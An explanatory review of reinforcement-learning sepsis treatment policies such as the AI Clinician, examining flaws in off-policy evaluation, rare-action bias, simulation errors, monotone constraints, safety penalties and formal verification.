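*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that uses *reinforcement learning*, which learns a treatment policy by estimating which sequence of actions leads to the best long-run outcome. A program can learn a board game this way by playing millions of games and learning from its losses. Nobody can let a program experiment on patients like that, so the AI Clinician learned from what doctors had already done in 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the middle of the three Boston releases.

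| Part | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Time step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis |
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, formed from 48 characteristics |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
| Reward | +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if not |

For each drug, the lowest level is no drug, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses doctors gave.

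To estimate how patients respond, the team counted. If doctors took an action in some state 100 times, and 30 of those patients were in a certain other state four hours later, the estimated chance of that move is 30%. The team left out actions that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a state. The program then calculated a value for each remaining action:

value of an action = sum, over all possible next states, of chance of that state × (reward on reaching it + 0.99 × value of the best action there)

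Suppose action A leads within four hours to discharge and survival for 10% of patients, to death for 2%, and to a state with a value of 60 for the rest. Its value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 + 0.88 × 0.99 × 60, or about 60. Action B leads to discharge and survival for 5%, to death for 5%, and to a state with a value of 70 for the rest, so its value is about 62. The system would recommend B, although A leads to more discharges and fewer deaths in the first four hours.

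The program repeats this calculation until the values stop changing, then recommends the action with the highest value in each state. The method assumes that the state contains everything about a patient that affects what happens next. Two patients in the same state get the same advice, even if one has been ill for three days and the other for three hours.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

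The developers wanted to know how patients would fare under the new policy without trying it on anyone. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from data produced by a different policy, here the doctors' own. The AI Clinician's developers used a version called weighted importance sampling, which averages the rewards of past patients but gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would have:

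weight of a patient = product, over all steps, of (chance that the new policy gives the treatment the doctor gave ÷ chance that doctors give it in that state)

For this test, the team made the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. Suppose a doctor chose an action that doctors choose 40% of the time in that state. The step multiplies the patient's weight by about 2.5 if the policy recommends the same action, and by about 0.001 if it recommends a different one. So a patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once hardly counts.

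The team built 500 versions of the system from different selections of the data and chose one with a reliably high score. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals, where it scored 84.5 and the doctors' own treatment scored 56.9. If we ignore the factor of 0.99, a score of 0 means that half of the patients die and 100 means that none do. A score of 84.5 would then mean that about 8% die, whereas 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital.

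The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Doctors gave patients vasopressors 17% of the time, and its policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The 2018 paper concluded that the value of the system's treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", but it also called for clinical trials.

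### A policy of giving no drugs also scored well

For comparison, the developers scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Since few doctors would leave severe sepsis untreated, the result casts doubt on the scoring method.

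An invented example shows how a policy of never giving either drug can score higher than the doctors. Of 1,000 patients, 600 have mild sepsis and receive neither drug, and 5% of them die. The other 400 are in shock and all receive drugs, and 40% of them die. Overall, 19% of the patients die, which gives the doctors a score of 62. The no-drug policy agrees with the doctors only on the mild cases, so its score is based only on those patients and comes to 90. Untreated patients in shock would lower that score, but the records contain none.

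Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, described this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. They trained similar policies on data from 19,275 MIMIC-III patients and found that never treating anyone scored best by one common method.

Gottesman and colleagues also counted how many patients a score depended on. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended at every step. Those 25 stayed for about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for patients overall. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's 1% allowance for other actions keeps every patient's weight above zero, but the factors in that weight can be as small as 0.001,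 so its score probably also depends on few patients.

Another scoring method uses the model's own predictions of what would happen to patients, so it doesn't need patients whose actual treatment matched the policy's. But it gave the learned policy an implausibly high score of about 70. Rewards in this study shrank by 5% with each step, so after a typical stay of 13 steps, even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 51. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and also leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

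The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's is also weak evidence for its advice. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose their own policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the graph had much the same shape for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses are small on the scale of the graph, so the gap mainly measures how much the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

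The advice can also change with arbitrary choices in the analysis. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and trained a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

### The critique and the developers' reply

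Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician to see what such a policy recommends for individual patients. They used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both drugs. Of these patients, 40% died. The best policy scored 40, compared with between 15 and 20 for the doctors. Yet in the one patient whose course the critique plots in detail, the policy recommended no treatment even though blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period.

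Jeter and colleagues blame both the design and the scoring. The policy earns a reward only for survival at 90 days, so it may never learn that vasopressors raise blood pressure. If it departs from the doctors' treatment in patients who are likely to die, those deaths have almost no effect on its score. Four-hour steps can also hide the reason for a treatment. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The averaged data may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

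A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that their system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses for patients. They objected that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that a single patient proves little. That patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests that the data leave out something important about the case.

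The developers agreed that the no-drug score is misleading because it depends only on the healthiest patients. They denied that their own policy's score benefits in the same way, arguing that a bias towards healthy patients would have led the policy to recommend no drugs, when in fact it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But the recommended doses are weak evidence of whether the score is too high, because the score wasn't used to learn them. The AI Clinician learned its doses from counts of how patients moved between states, and the developers used the score only to choose among finished versions.

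The developers' reply is stronger on the medical knowledge that the critics used to judge the advice. Jeter and colleagues wrote that giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure would universally count as harm. The developers cited a randomised trial, published since their paper, in which earlier vasopressor treatment brought shock under control more often. They added that trials comparing blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. Unusual advice about vasopressors is therefore not necessarily wrong, although none of these trials tested the AI Clinician's doses.

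The developers conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and that this first model could have learned some incorrect decisions. They also identified a flaw in their comparison of actual and recommended doses. It averaged the differences over each patient's whole stay, so a patient who received a litre of fluid more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

### Choosing patients to inspect

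In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) developed a more systematic way to find revealing patients. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions using the developers' published code. The model's estimated probabilities of moving between states can also be used to simulate patients. Starting from a real patient's state, the program takes the recommended action, draws the next state at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the simulated patient survives, dies or reaches 20 steps. A clinician can then compare the simulated course with the patient's actual notes.

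The researchers chose cases in two ways. To find surprisingly aggressive advice, they looked for states where the recommended action was much more intensive than usual care and doctors had taken it at most 1% of the time. To find surprisingly good predicted outcomes, they ran five simulations from each patient's first recorded state. They then averaged the results by starting state and looked for states where simulated patients did much better than the real ones.

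The AI Clinician gave aggressive advice for a patient state in which most measurements were normal and the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Doctors most often gave these patients 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The AI Clinician recommended 848 millilitres and a moderate dose of vasopressor.

One woman in this state was recovering from heart bypass surgery. Within a day, staff had taken her off sedation and removed her breathing tube. X-rays had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. Twenty hours into her stay, the system recommended restarting both fluids and vasopressors, which would probably have put more fluid into her lungs. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving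 a vasopressor. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed at the next step, although vasopressors act within half an hour.

The extracts from her notes do not mention an infection. The researchers had identified sepsis automatically from antibiotic prescriptions, laboratory tests and an organ failure score, and patients recovering from surgery may meet those criteria without having sepsis. Hripcsak's New York data had a similar problem, because some patients counted as having pneumonia did not have it.

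The second patient was a man who had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer, with pneumonia and a large amount of fluid around one lung. Doctors, the patient and his family agreed to stop aggressive treatment and keep him comfortable, and he died soon afterwards. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, and in two his stay ended after four hours. Adjusting fluids and vasopressors could not have cured the tumour that was killing him. The reward also conflicted with the final aim of his care, which was comfort.

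### Why simulated patients leave on vasopressors

Two patients cannot show that a model is wrong in general, so Ji and colleagues checked the whole dataset. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were on vasopressors at their last step, compared with 4.9% of such real patients in the training data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them for a while before letting them leave.

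One cause is the way the developers prepared the data. Their code stops each patient's record after 20 steps, or 80 hours, even if the patient is still in intensive care. It then adds a final move to "survived" or "died", depending on whether the patient survived the 90 days. A patient who was still critically ill after 80 hours and recovered weeks later appears to have gone straight from critical illness to survival.

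The model does not track how long a patient has been ill, so it spreads these false endings over the whole stay. Suppose 100 patients remain in one state for a week and later recover. Each contributes 19 moves from that state back to itself and one move to "survived". The model therefore gives patients in this state a 5% chance of leaving at every step. In a simulation, more than a quarter would leave within the first day, although none of the real patients did. The same fault may help explain Gottesman's impossible score of 70, which also implied very short stays.

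The developers had earlier tested their model by simulation and found that it closely matched the data. Under the doctors' own treatment, 22.47% of simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data, and stays averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. Ji and colleagues compared the full range of lengths and found a mismatch that didn't show in the averages. Many real records run until the cut-off, while simulated stays are most often very short and become steadily rarer as they get longer.

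Coarse time steps also contribute. The data record the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step. If a patient receives a vasopressor at the start of a step and recovers enough to leave by the end, the data show the patient leaving while still on the drug.

These two causes probably do not explain the whole gap. Even among survivors whose records the code had cut off, only 10.3% were on vasopressors at the end. The policy also recommends vasopressors far more often than doctors give them, so if simulated stays can end at almost any moment, many will end while the patient is on them.

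### Six survivors out of six

Rare actions help explain why the policy recommends so much vasopressor. In the bypass patient's state, doctors had taken the recommended action only six times, and all six patients survived. They had taken the most common action 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived, a raw survival rate of 91.9%.

Six patients are too few to support that conclusion. If the rare action were no better than the common one, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. A simple correction for small samples is to add one imagined survivor and one imagined death to each group:

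| | Rare action | Common action |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the records | 6 of 6 (100%) | 148 of 161 (91.9%) |
| After adding one survivor and one death | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 149 of 163 (91.4%) |

The common action looks better after the correction, though this does not prove that it is better. The original ranking depended on there being no deaths among six people.

The problem grows when a program chooses among many actions. Suppose there are five rare actions, each taken for six patients and each exactly as good as the common one. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is about 99%, and the program will choose one that does. The developers left out actions taken fewer than five times, but that does not prevent this error, because an action taken six times is still included.

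Ji and colleagues found the pattern across the model. In the 100 states where doctors had most rarely taken the recommended action, they had taken it about six times per state, and the most common action about 155 times. The most common action involved no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors in 87 and large doses in 49. The 100 states account for about a quarter of the training data.

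In their reply, the developers had presented similar figures as a sign of safety. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less.

Trajectory inspection is good at finding errors with extreme consequences, but it can easily miss bad advice that looks ordinary or a predicted outcome that is only slightly too good. It can also flag a useful treatment as an error when doctors have been slow to adopt it. A reviewer who sees an unusual recommendation for vasopressors cannot tell from a few patients' notes whether earlier treatment would have helped.

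### Too little treatment for the sickest patients

Other policies trained on the same records make the opposite error. Gottesman and colleagues found that theirs tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the program estimates low values for the usual treatments. Without data on what happens when such patients go untreated, it can estimate a higher value for something doctors rarely or never do.

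*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes another way the same error can arise. If a state contains both very sick and fairly healthy patients, the healthier ones receive less treatment and survive more often. The program cannot distinguish the two groups, so it recommends less treatment for everyone in that state. This confounding by indication occurs even when the original records contain the measurements that distinguish the groups, because sorting patients into states discards much of that detail.

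Liu and colleagues tried to form better states from 21,189 intensive care stays by giving more weight, before sorting patients, to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Patients with and without shock then shared states less often, and those who did had received more similar doses of vasopressor. The warning sign remained, though, because a policy of no vasopressors and as little fluid as possible still scored about as well as the doctors, and the learned policy resembled that policy more than the doctors' treatment.

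The study also judged 69.9% of the doctors' treatment choices to be worse than its own recommendation with 99% confidence. It calculated this confidence by bootstrap resampling, which cannot detect a bias in the original records, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their method does help when a rare action has mixed outcomes, because the action's value then varies widely between resamples and the system can offer a range of acceptable doses. But an action with six survivors out of six cases would have only survivors in every resample, so at least its immediate benefit would still look certain.

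Limiting the treatments a program can choose from can also distort its advice. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it ventilated them much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could give. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its options. The AI Clinician controls only those two treatments, so it could not give the second patient chemotherapy or drain the fluid around his lung.

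### Can the records show what the drugs do?

All these methods assume that differences in dose have some detectable effect in the records. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this with hourly data on 33,779 patients at hospitals in Boston and elsewhere in the United States. They trained models to predict how a patient's severity of illness would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Only some of the models received data on the doses of fluid and vasopressor that doctors gave during that time.

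Knowing the doses barely improved the predictions. Even when Park and colleagues replaced each patient's doses with another patient's, the errors hardly changed. Doctors do give similar patients different doses, because models trained to predict the doses from patients' conditions did poorly, especially for fluids. The doses therefore contained information that the patients' conditions didn't already provide, but the variation in dose seems to make little measurable difference over those hours.

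Park and colleagues suggest that a range of doses may work about equally well for a given patient. Unrecorded differences between patients may matter more than the dose, or the models may not have used the dose information. Confounding by indication could also hide a real benefit if doctors give more vasopressor to patients who are about to get worse. Short-term severity scores cannot rule out an effect on survival at 90 days.

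The result still makes a large improvement in survival harder to believe. The AI Clinician's score implies that changing the doses of two drugs could prevent around half of the deaths, yet a model that tracks the same drugs hour by hour can barely distinguish between the doses patients received. Lyu and colleagues' generative model did find an effect of vasopressors on blood pressure, but in the wrong direction.

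### Research since 2025

Researchers have since retrained the AI Clinician under explicit safety rules, and others have changed its four-hour time step or its learning method. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. The study's programs excluded actions that doctors were unlikely to take in a given state, which reduces the problem of rare actions.

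Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and generally scored best under one of the two training methods, but the differences were small. When the researchers evaluated that method's policies on data in four-hour steps, those trained with one-hour, two-hour and four-hour steps all scored about 94.9. The doctors scored 94.1, on a scale where 100 means everyone survives. During model selection, the highest scores tended to depend on the fewest patients. The recommended doses still differed substantially from the doctors', and Sun and Tang say this may limit the policies' clinical use. Their comparison does not show whether shorter steps would stop simulated patients from leaving on vasopressors.

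*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to keep the advice closer to normal practice. The language model learns to imitate doctors and suggests several of the usual 25 actions, and a second model, trained on outcomes, chooses among them. On MIMIC-III patients set aside for testing, the combined policy scored higher than the doctors under two methods of off-policy evaluation. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that, even with imitation, the records may not contain enough similar cases for every action the system selects. The policy still works in four-hour steps.

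Using such a system earlier in a patient's care would raise other problems. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a study of whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment. The system would have had to fill in many missing inputs, and the patients' care differed from the intensive care it had learned from.

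None of these studies tested a policy's advice on patients. *Medical world models* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients, warns that a faulty simulator can amplify the bias in records and calls for prospective validation. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains a policy on the same 25 actions and cannot test it on live patients, so its measures include agreement with doctors. A policy that mostly agrees with doctors has less room to improve on their treatment, but the further a policy departs from what they did, the fewer past patients' records can show whether its advice is safe.

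## Models made to obey medical rules

Nothing in the AI Clinician's design stopped it from recommending vasopressors for a woman who was recovering well from heart surgery. Developers can rule out some mistakes in advance by building medical knowledge into a system, for example by fixing the direction of a risk curve or restricting the treatments a policy may choose. They can also specify what a finished policy must achieve and calculate whether it does.

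### Curves that can only rise

A *monotone constraint* forces predicted risk to move in only one direction as a characteristic increases. An increasing constraint on creatinine, for example, requires that

predicted risk at creatinine a ≤ predicted risk at creatinine b

whenever a ≤ b and everything else about the patient is the same. The curve may stay flat, but it may not fall.

XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* explains how to add such constraints to boosted trees. A tree splits patients into groups, such as those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL and those at 4 or above, and gives each group a score. If the group with higher creatinine would get the lower score, the program rejects the split or gives both groups the same score. If the low group scores 0.2 and the high group 0.6, a later split could still give some patients in the low group 0.8, more than patients with higher creatinine get.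 The program prevents this by setting a boundary, say at 0.4, that no later score on either side may cross. Each tree's score then never falls as creatinine rises, so the sum of the trees' scores never falls either.

Developers can also correct a curve after fitting the model. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, part of the manual for a program that fits generalized additive models, describes a function that does this by *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Wherever a group scores lower than the group before it, the method replaces both scores with their average, and it repeats this until no falls remain. Suppose a model has learned these scores, in log odds, for four groups of equal size:

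| Creatinine | Learned score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raised | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Very high | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The scores fall only once, from 0.9 to 0.3. Those two average 0.6, which is no lower than the score before them, so the method stops.

The correction puts the scores in an acceptable order, but the untreated risk is still unknown. If dialysis caused the fall, the untreated score of the very high group should be above 0.9, not 0.6. The correction also lowers the score of the high group, cutting those patients' predicted odds of death by about a quarter, although nothing suggests that 0.9 was too high. A cautious editor would instead raise the very high group to 0.9, much as the GAM Changer team did for patients over 100. The correction depends on patient numbers but uses no information about dialysis. If the high group had nine times as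 many patients as the very high group, both would get 0.84.

### Ways around a constraint

In *Monotone models*, an online discussion with InterpretML's developers, Garve asked for constraints that apply during model fitting. Rich Caruana warned in reply that if the data contain two copies of the same characteristic and the developer constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint while the constrained curve still looks correct.

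Many variables in medical data carry nearly the same information. Creatinine and urea, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. If a developer constrains only the creatinine curve, the urea curve may fall at high levels instead, and patients with failing kidneys may get the same low total score as before. Caruana pointed out that this can happen in any type of model, though it is easier to see in one with readable curves.

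InterpretML therefore recommends correcting curves after fitting, when the original violation is still visible. However, the function changes one curve at a time and does not change pairwise terms, so a term that combines creatinine with age could still make risk fall. Several people in Garve's discussion preferred constraints during fitting because the rest of the model can then adapt to them. Caruana agreed that this is the better method when every characteristic needs a constraint.

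### What constraints cost in accuracy

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, measured the downside of making a model obey medical rules, using data from 435 patients in a British bladder cancer trial. Cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at the earliest tumour stage but only 28.4% of those at the next. The researchers suspect that patients with more advanced disease received more intensive treatment, but the trial did not record treatment in a way that would let them test this.

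They fitted boosted trees without constraints. Then, for each patient, they changed one characteristic to the next worse value in the data, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of the tests for tumour stage and 90.2% of those for carcinoma in situ, a flat, high-grade form of the disease. Even for the number of tumours, where the raw data agreed with medical teaching, it fell in 19.7% of tests. Constraints can therefore also remove errors that come from noise in a small dataset.

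The team then refitted the model, using established risk tables to constrain the direction of effect for seven characteristics. The AUC was 0.718 without the constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the constrained model almost stopped using stage rather than learning that a higher stage raises risk. Stage fell to 17th of 18 characteristics in importance, and carcinoma in situ came last. The model recovered its accuracy from the unconstrained characteristics. Abbas and colleagues reasonably consider a model with no stage effect safer than one with a reversed effect. But some of the other characteristics may now carry part of the old pattern, as Caruana warned. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving out variables that directly repeated stage or carcinoma in situ. Their direction test cannot show whether they succeeded, because a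 constrained characteristic always passes it.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, also found no loss of accuracy in a much larger group of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer in the United States. They asked five clinicians how each characteristic should affect ten-year survival, and used the answers to constrain the effects of nine characteristics in the model, including age, tumour stage and the results of a blood test. Trained on all the data, the model had an AUC of 0.77 with or without the constraints. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained model was more accurate.

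When the researchers deliberately reversed all nine constraints, accuracy fell at every training set size. A drop in accuracy can therefore reveal a badly wrong set of rules, but it may not reveal a single wrong rule, since the bladder cancer constraints contradicted the recorded pattern for stage without lowering accuracy.

Vallon and colleagues also asked six clinicians to compare the two models on 216 patients. For each patient, the clinicians saw which characteristics had most influenced each model's prediction, but not which model was constrained. They preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which is close to chance, although they chose it more often when the two explanations differed more. Reviewing predictions one patient at a time is evidently a poor way to check whether a model obeys medical rules.

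### Rules that hide a problem

A constraint can hide an error without correcting it. Without constraints, the intensive care risk score in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) gave patients with a coma score of 3, the worst possible, a lower risk than patients with a score of 6. The paper acknowledges that this pattern reflects the training data, but imposes a constraint because the pattern contradicts medical knowledge.

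The cause may be an error that Gennatas and colleagues found in older data from the same Boston hospital. Those data gave patients with breathing tubes the lowest coma score. If so, the constraint makes the curve look right while the wrong scores remain in the data. A team that saw only the constrained curve would have no reason to look for the errors. Developers can avoid this by first fitting the model without constraints and investigating each violation before correcting it.

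A medical rule can also build confounding by indication into a model. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes a model in which predicted risk is not allowed to fall as creatinine or the vasopressor dose rises. Creatinine reflects the patient's condition, but a vasopressor is a treatment. Patients on high doses are usually in severe shock, so the rule may do no harm when the model forecasts outcomes under existing care. But if a doctor used the model to compare doses, a higher dose would never appear to protect the kidneys, even in a patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low.

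### Limiting the treatments a policy can choose

The simplest way to restrict a treatment policy is to forbid certain actions. For example, a program that recommends antibiotic doses could exclude any dose above the safe limit for the patient's kidney function. Developers can instead subtract points from the reward when the policy chooses a dangerous action, which discourages the action but still allows it if the expected benefit is large enough. They can also keep the policy close to current practice, as Sun and Tang did by excluding treatments that clinicians rarely chose. This doesn't require a list of dangerous actions, but the policy also copies clinicians' bad habits.

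Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used penalties to retrain the AI Clinician. The team, which included some of the system's original developers, drew on expert clinicians and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much. They then counted how often the doctors in the MIMIC-III records made each one.

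| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, and high pressure in the central veins | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

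The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors in three of the four situations, with no clear difference in the fourth, where pressure in the central veins was low. The researchers then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward for every unsafe decision. They found this figure by trial and error.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all 984,269 decisions |
|---|---|---|
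| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors, but only 6% fewer than the original system, so retraining left most of the unsafe recommendations in place.

The way the AI Clinician groups patients may be one reason. If 10% of the patients in a group have a blood pressure below 55, the average penalty for giving no treatment is 3 points, not 30. If giving no treatment otherwise scores 5 points more than the alternatives, the system will still recommend it for the whole group, including the 10% in danger. A rule that checked each patient's blood pressure and blocked the recommendation for those below 55 would not have this weakness.

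The team also estimated how well patients would do under each policy. The original system scored 99.5, the retrained system 90 and the doctors 0. The penalties account for at least some of the retrained system's drop from the original score. But if the scale is the same as in 2018, almost no patients would die under the original system and half would die under the doctors. Neither is believable, so we can't conclude from these scores that retraining preserved the quality of the advice.

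### Were the doctors' decisions unsafe?

By these definitions, doctors left more than half of the very low blood pressure readings almost untreated. Neglect or lack of time may explain some of this, but these patients tended to have less organ failure. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors may also deliberately keep blood pressure high in a patient with bleeding around the brain.

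The thresholds are also debatable. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean blood pressure above 65 in sepsis, but evidence is growing that no single target suits everyone (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*). Festor and colleagues therefore tried a range of blood pressure thresholds, and the original AI Clinician still generally made fewer unsafe decisions than doctors. The study did not examine whether patients fared worse after the decisions it called unsafe, so the counts show only how often decisions broke the four rules.

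The retrained system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because doing so avoids leaving low blood pressure untreated. The original system already recommended vasopressors far more often than doctors gave them, partly because of good results in a few patients. None of the four rules addresses that problem.

These rules would not have protected the woman recovering from heart surgery either. The fluid the AI Clinician recommended for her comes to 212 mL an hour, below the limit of 240, and the rule against vasopressors covers only the highest dose. She was in danger because she already had fluid in her lungs. Festor and colleagues do say that a fully developed system should cover this hazard, and they expect developers to add rules over time. New rules can stop known mistakes from recurring, but only after somebody has discovered each kind of mistake.

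### Stating requirements for a finished policy

A penalty influences training but does not guarantee the result. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) shows how to calculate what a trained policy does in a model of the patient. The COOL-MC software uses *probabilistic model checking*, which computes the exact probability that a system with random steps will meet a written requirement.

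Gross illustrates the method with a tiny model. In the first state, one treatment leads to survival in 30% of cases and to a second state in 70%. Another treatment leads to the second state in 40% of cases and to death in 60%. From the second state, 80% of patients survive. The chance of survival is therefore

- with the first treatment: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 86%
- with the other treatment: 0.40 × 0.80 = 32%

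No policy in this model can do better than 86% or worse than 32%. For larger models, the software solves the same kind of equation for all the states together.

Requirements take the form of short logical statements. In the notation COOL-MC uses, ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until":

- P_max(◇ survived) is the highest chance of survival that any policy can achieve.
- P_max(¬high_sofa U survived) is the highest chance of surviving without ever passing through a state of severe organ failure.

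Gross applied this to ICU-Sepsis, a public test model that other researchers had built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. It has just over 700 patient states and the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The survival rate ranges from 63.3% under the worst possible policy to 87.5% under the best. Under any policy, at most 46.7% of patients survive without ever having severe organ failure, and at least 52.7% pass through a state of low blood pressure.

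Gross then trained a neural network to imitate the best policy and refined it by reinforcement learning. During refinement, a safety mechanism called a shield replaced any treatment that was not among the best for that state in the model. The shield therefore added no separate medical rule. The finished network also achieved 87.5%.

The network gives the highest dose of fluid without a vasopressor to 54% of patients at some point. The AI Clinician, which was trained on much the same records, recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. This difference may partly arise because the AI Clinician could recommend treatments that doctors had given only five times in a given patient state, whereas ICU-Sepsis requires more than 20 cases before it estimates a treatment's effect.

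COOL-MC also exposed a weakness that the survival rate did not reveal. In 93.4% of states, the measurement that most influenced the network was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. A less worrying explanation may be that the network receives only about 700 fixed patient profiles and uses the fluid dose mainly to distinguish them. Either way, it could fail with real patients whose previous dose is unusual for their condition.

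### Correct proofs about an incorrect patient

These probabilities are exact for the model but not for patients. Suppose that only 60% of real patients in the second state of Gross's example survive, rather than the 80% in the model. The first treatment then gives a survival rate of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, even though 86% was calculated correctly from the model.

ICU-Sepsis uses the AI Clinician's method of preparing data, so it may have some of the same faults, such as the false early recoveries that Ji and colleagues found. Its states also group together patients whose illnesses differ. Checking the policy more thoroughly will not reveal these errors, because the policy and the check rely on the same model. Gross acknowledges that the states lose clinical detail and that the results should not guide medical practice.

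In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) found that ICU-Sepsis estimates outcomes directly from data for only 2,238 of its 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment. Doctors had used the other 87% too rarely. For those, the model uses the average outcome of patients in the same state who received one of the usual treatments. A dangerous dose that doctors avoid therefore looks about as safe as normal care.

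The software that comes with ICU-Sepsis also offers the opposite assumption, that every rarely used treatment leads to death. A policy that chooses treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0% under the usual assumption, almost the same as doctors, but only 0.8% under the opposite one. Gross's worst-case survival rate of 63.3% therefore results mostly from what the model assumes about rarely used treatments.

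### Which policies can researchers compare?

Alif, Mustari and Afrin calculate a range for each policy instead of a single figure. The lowest value assumes that every rarely used treatment is fatal. The highest assumes that every such treatment leads to survival. One policy certainly beats another, given the model's estimates for the common treatments, only if

lowest value of the first policy > highest value of the second policy

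They also calculate a more moderate upper limit, which assumes that rarely used treatments have *no hidden benefit*, meaning they are no better than the average of the usual ones. The table shows survival rates for five policies. Two come from the same learning method, one limited to common treatments and the other free to use any.

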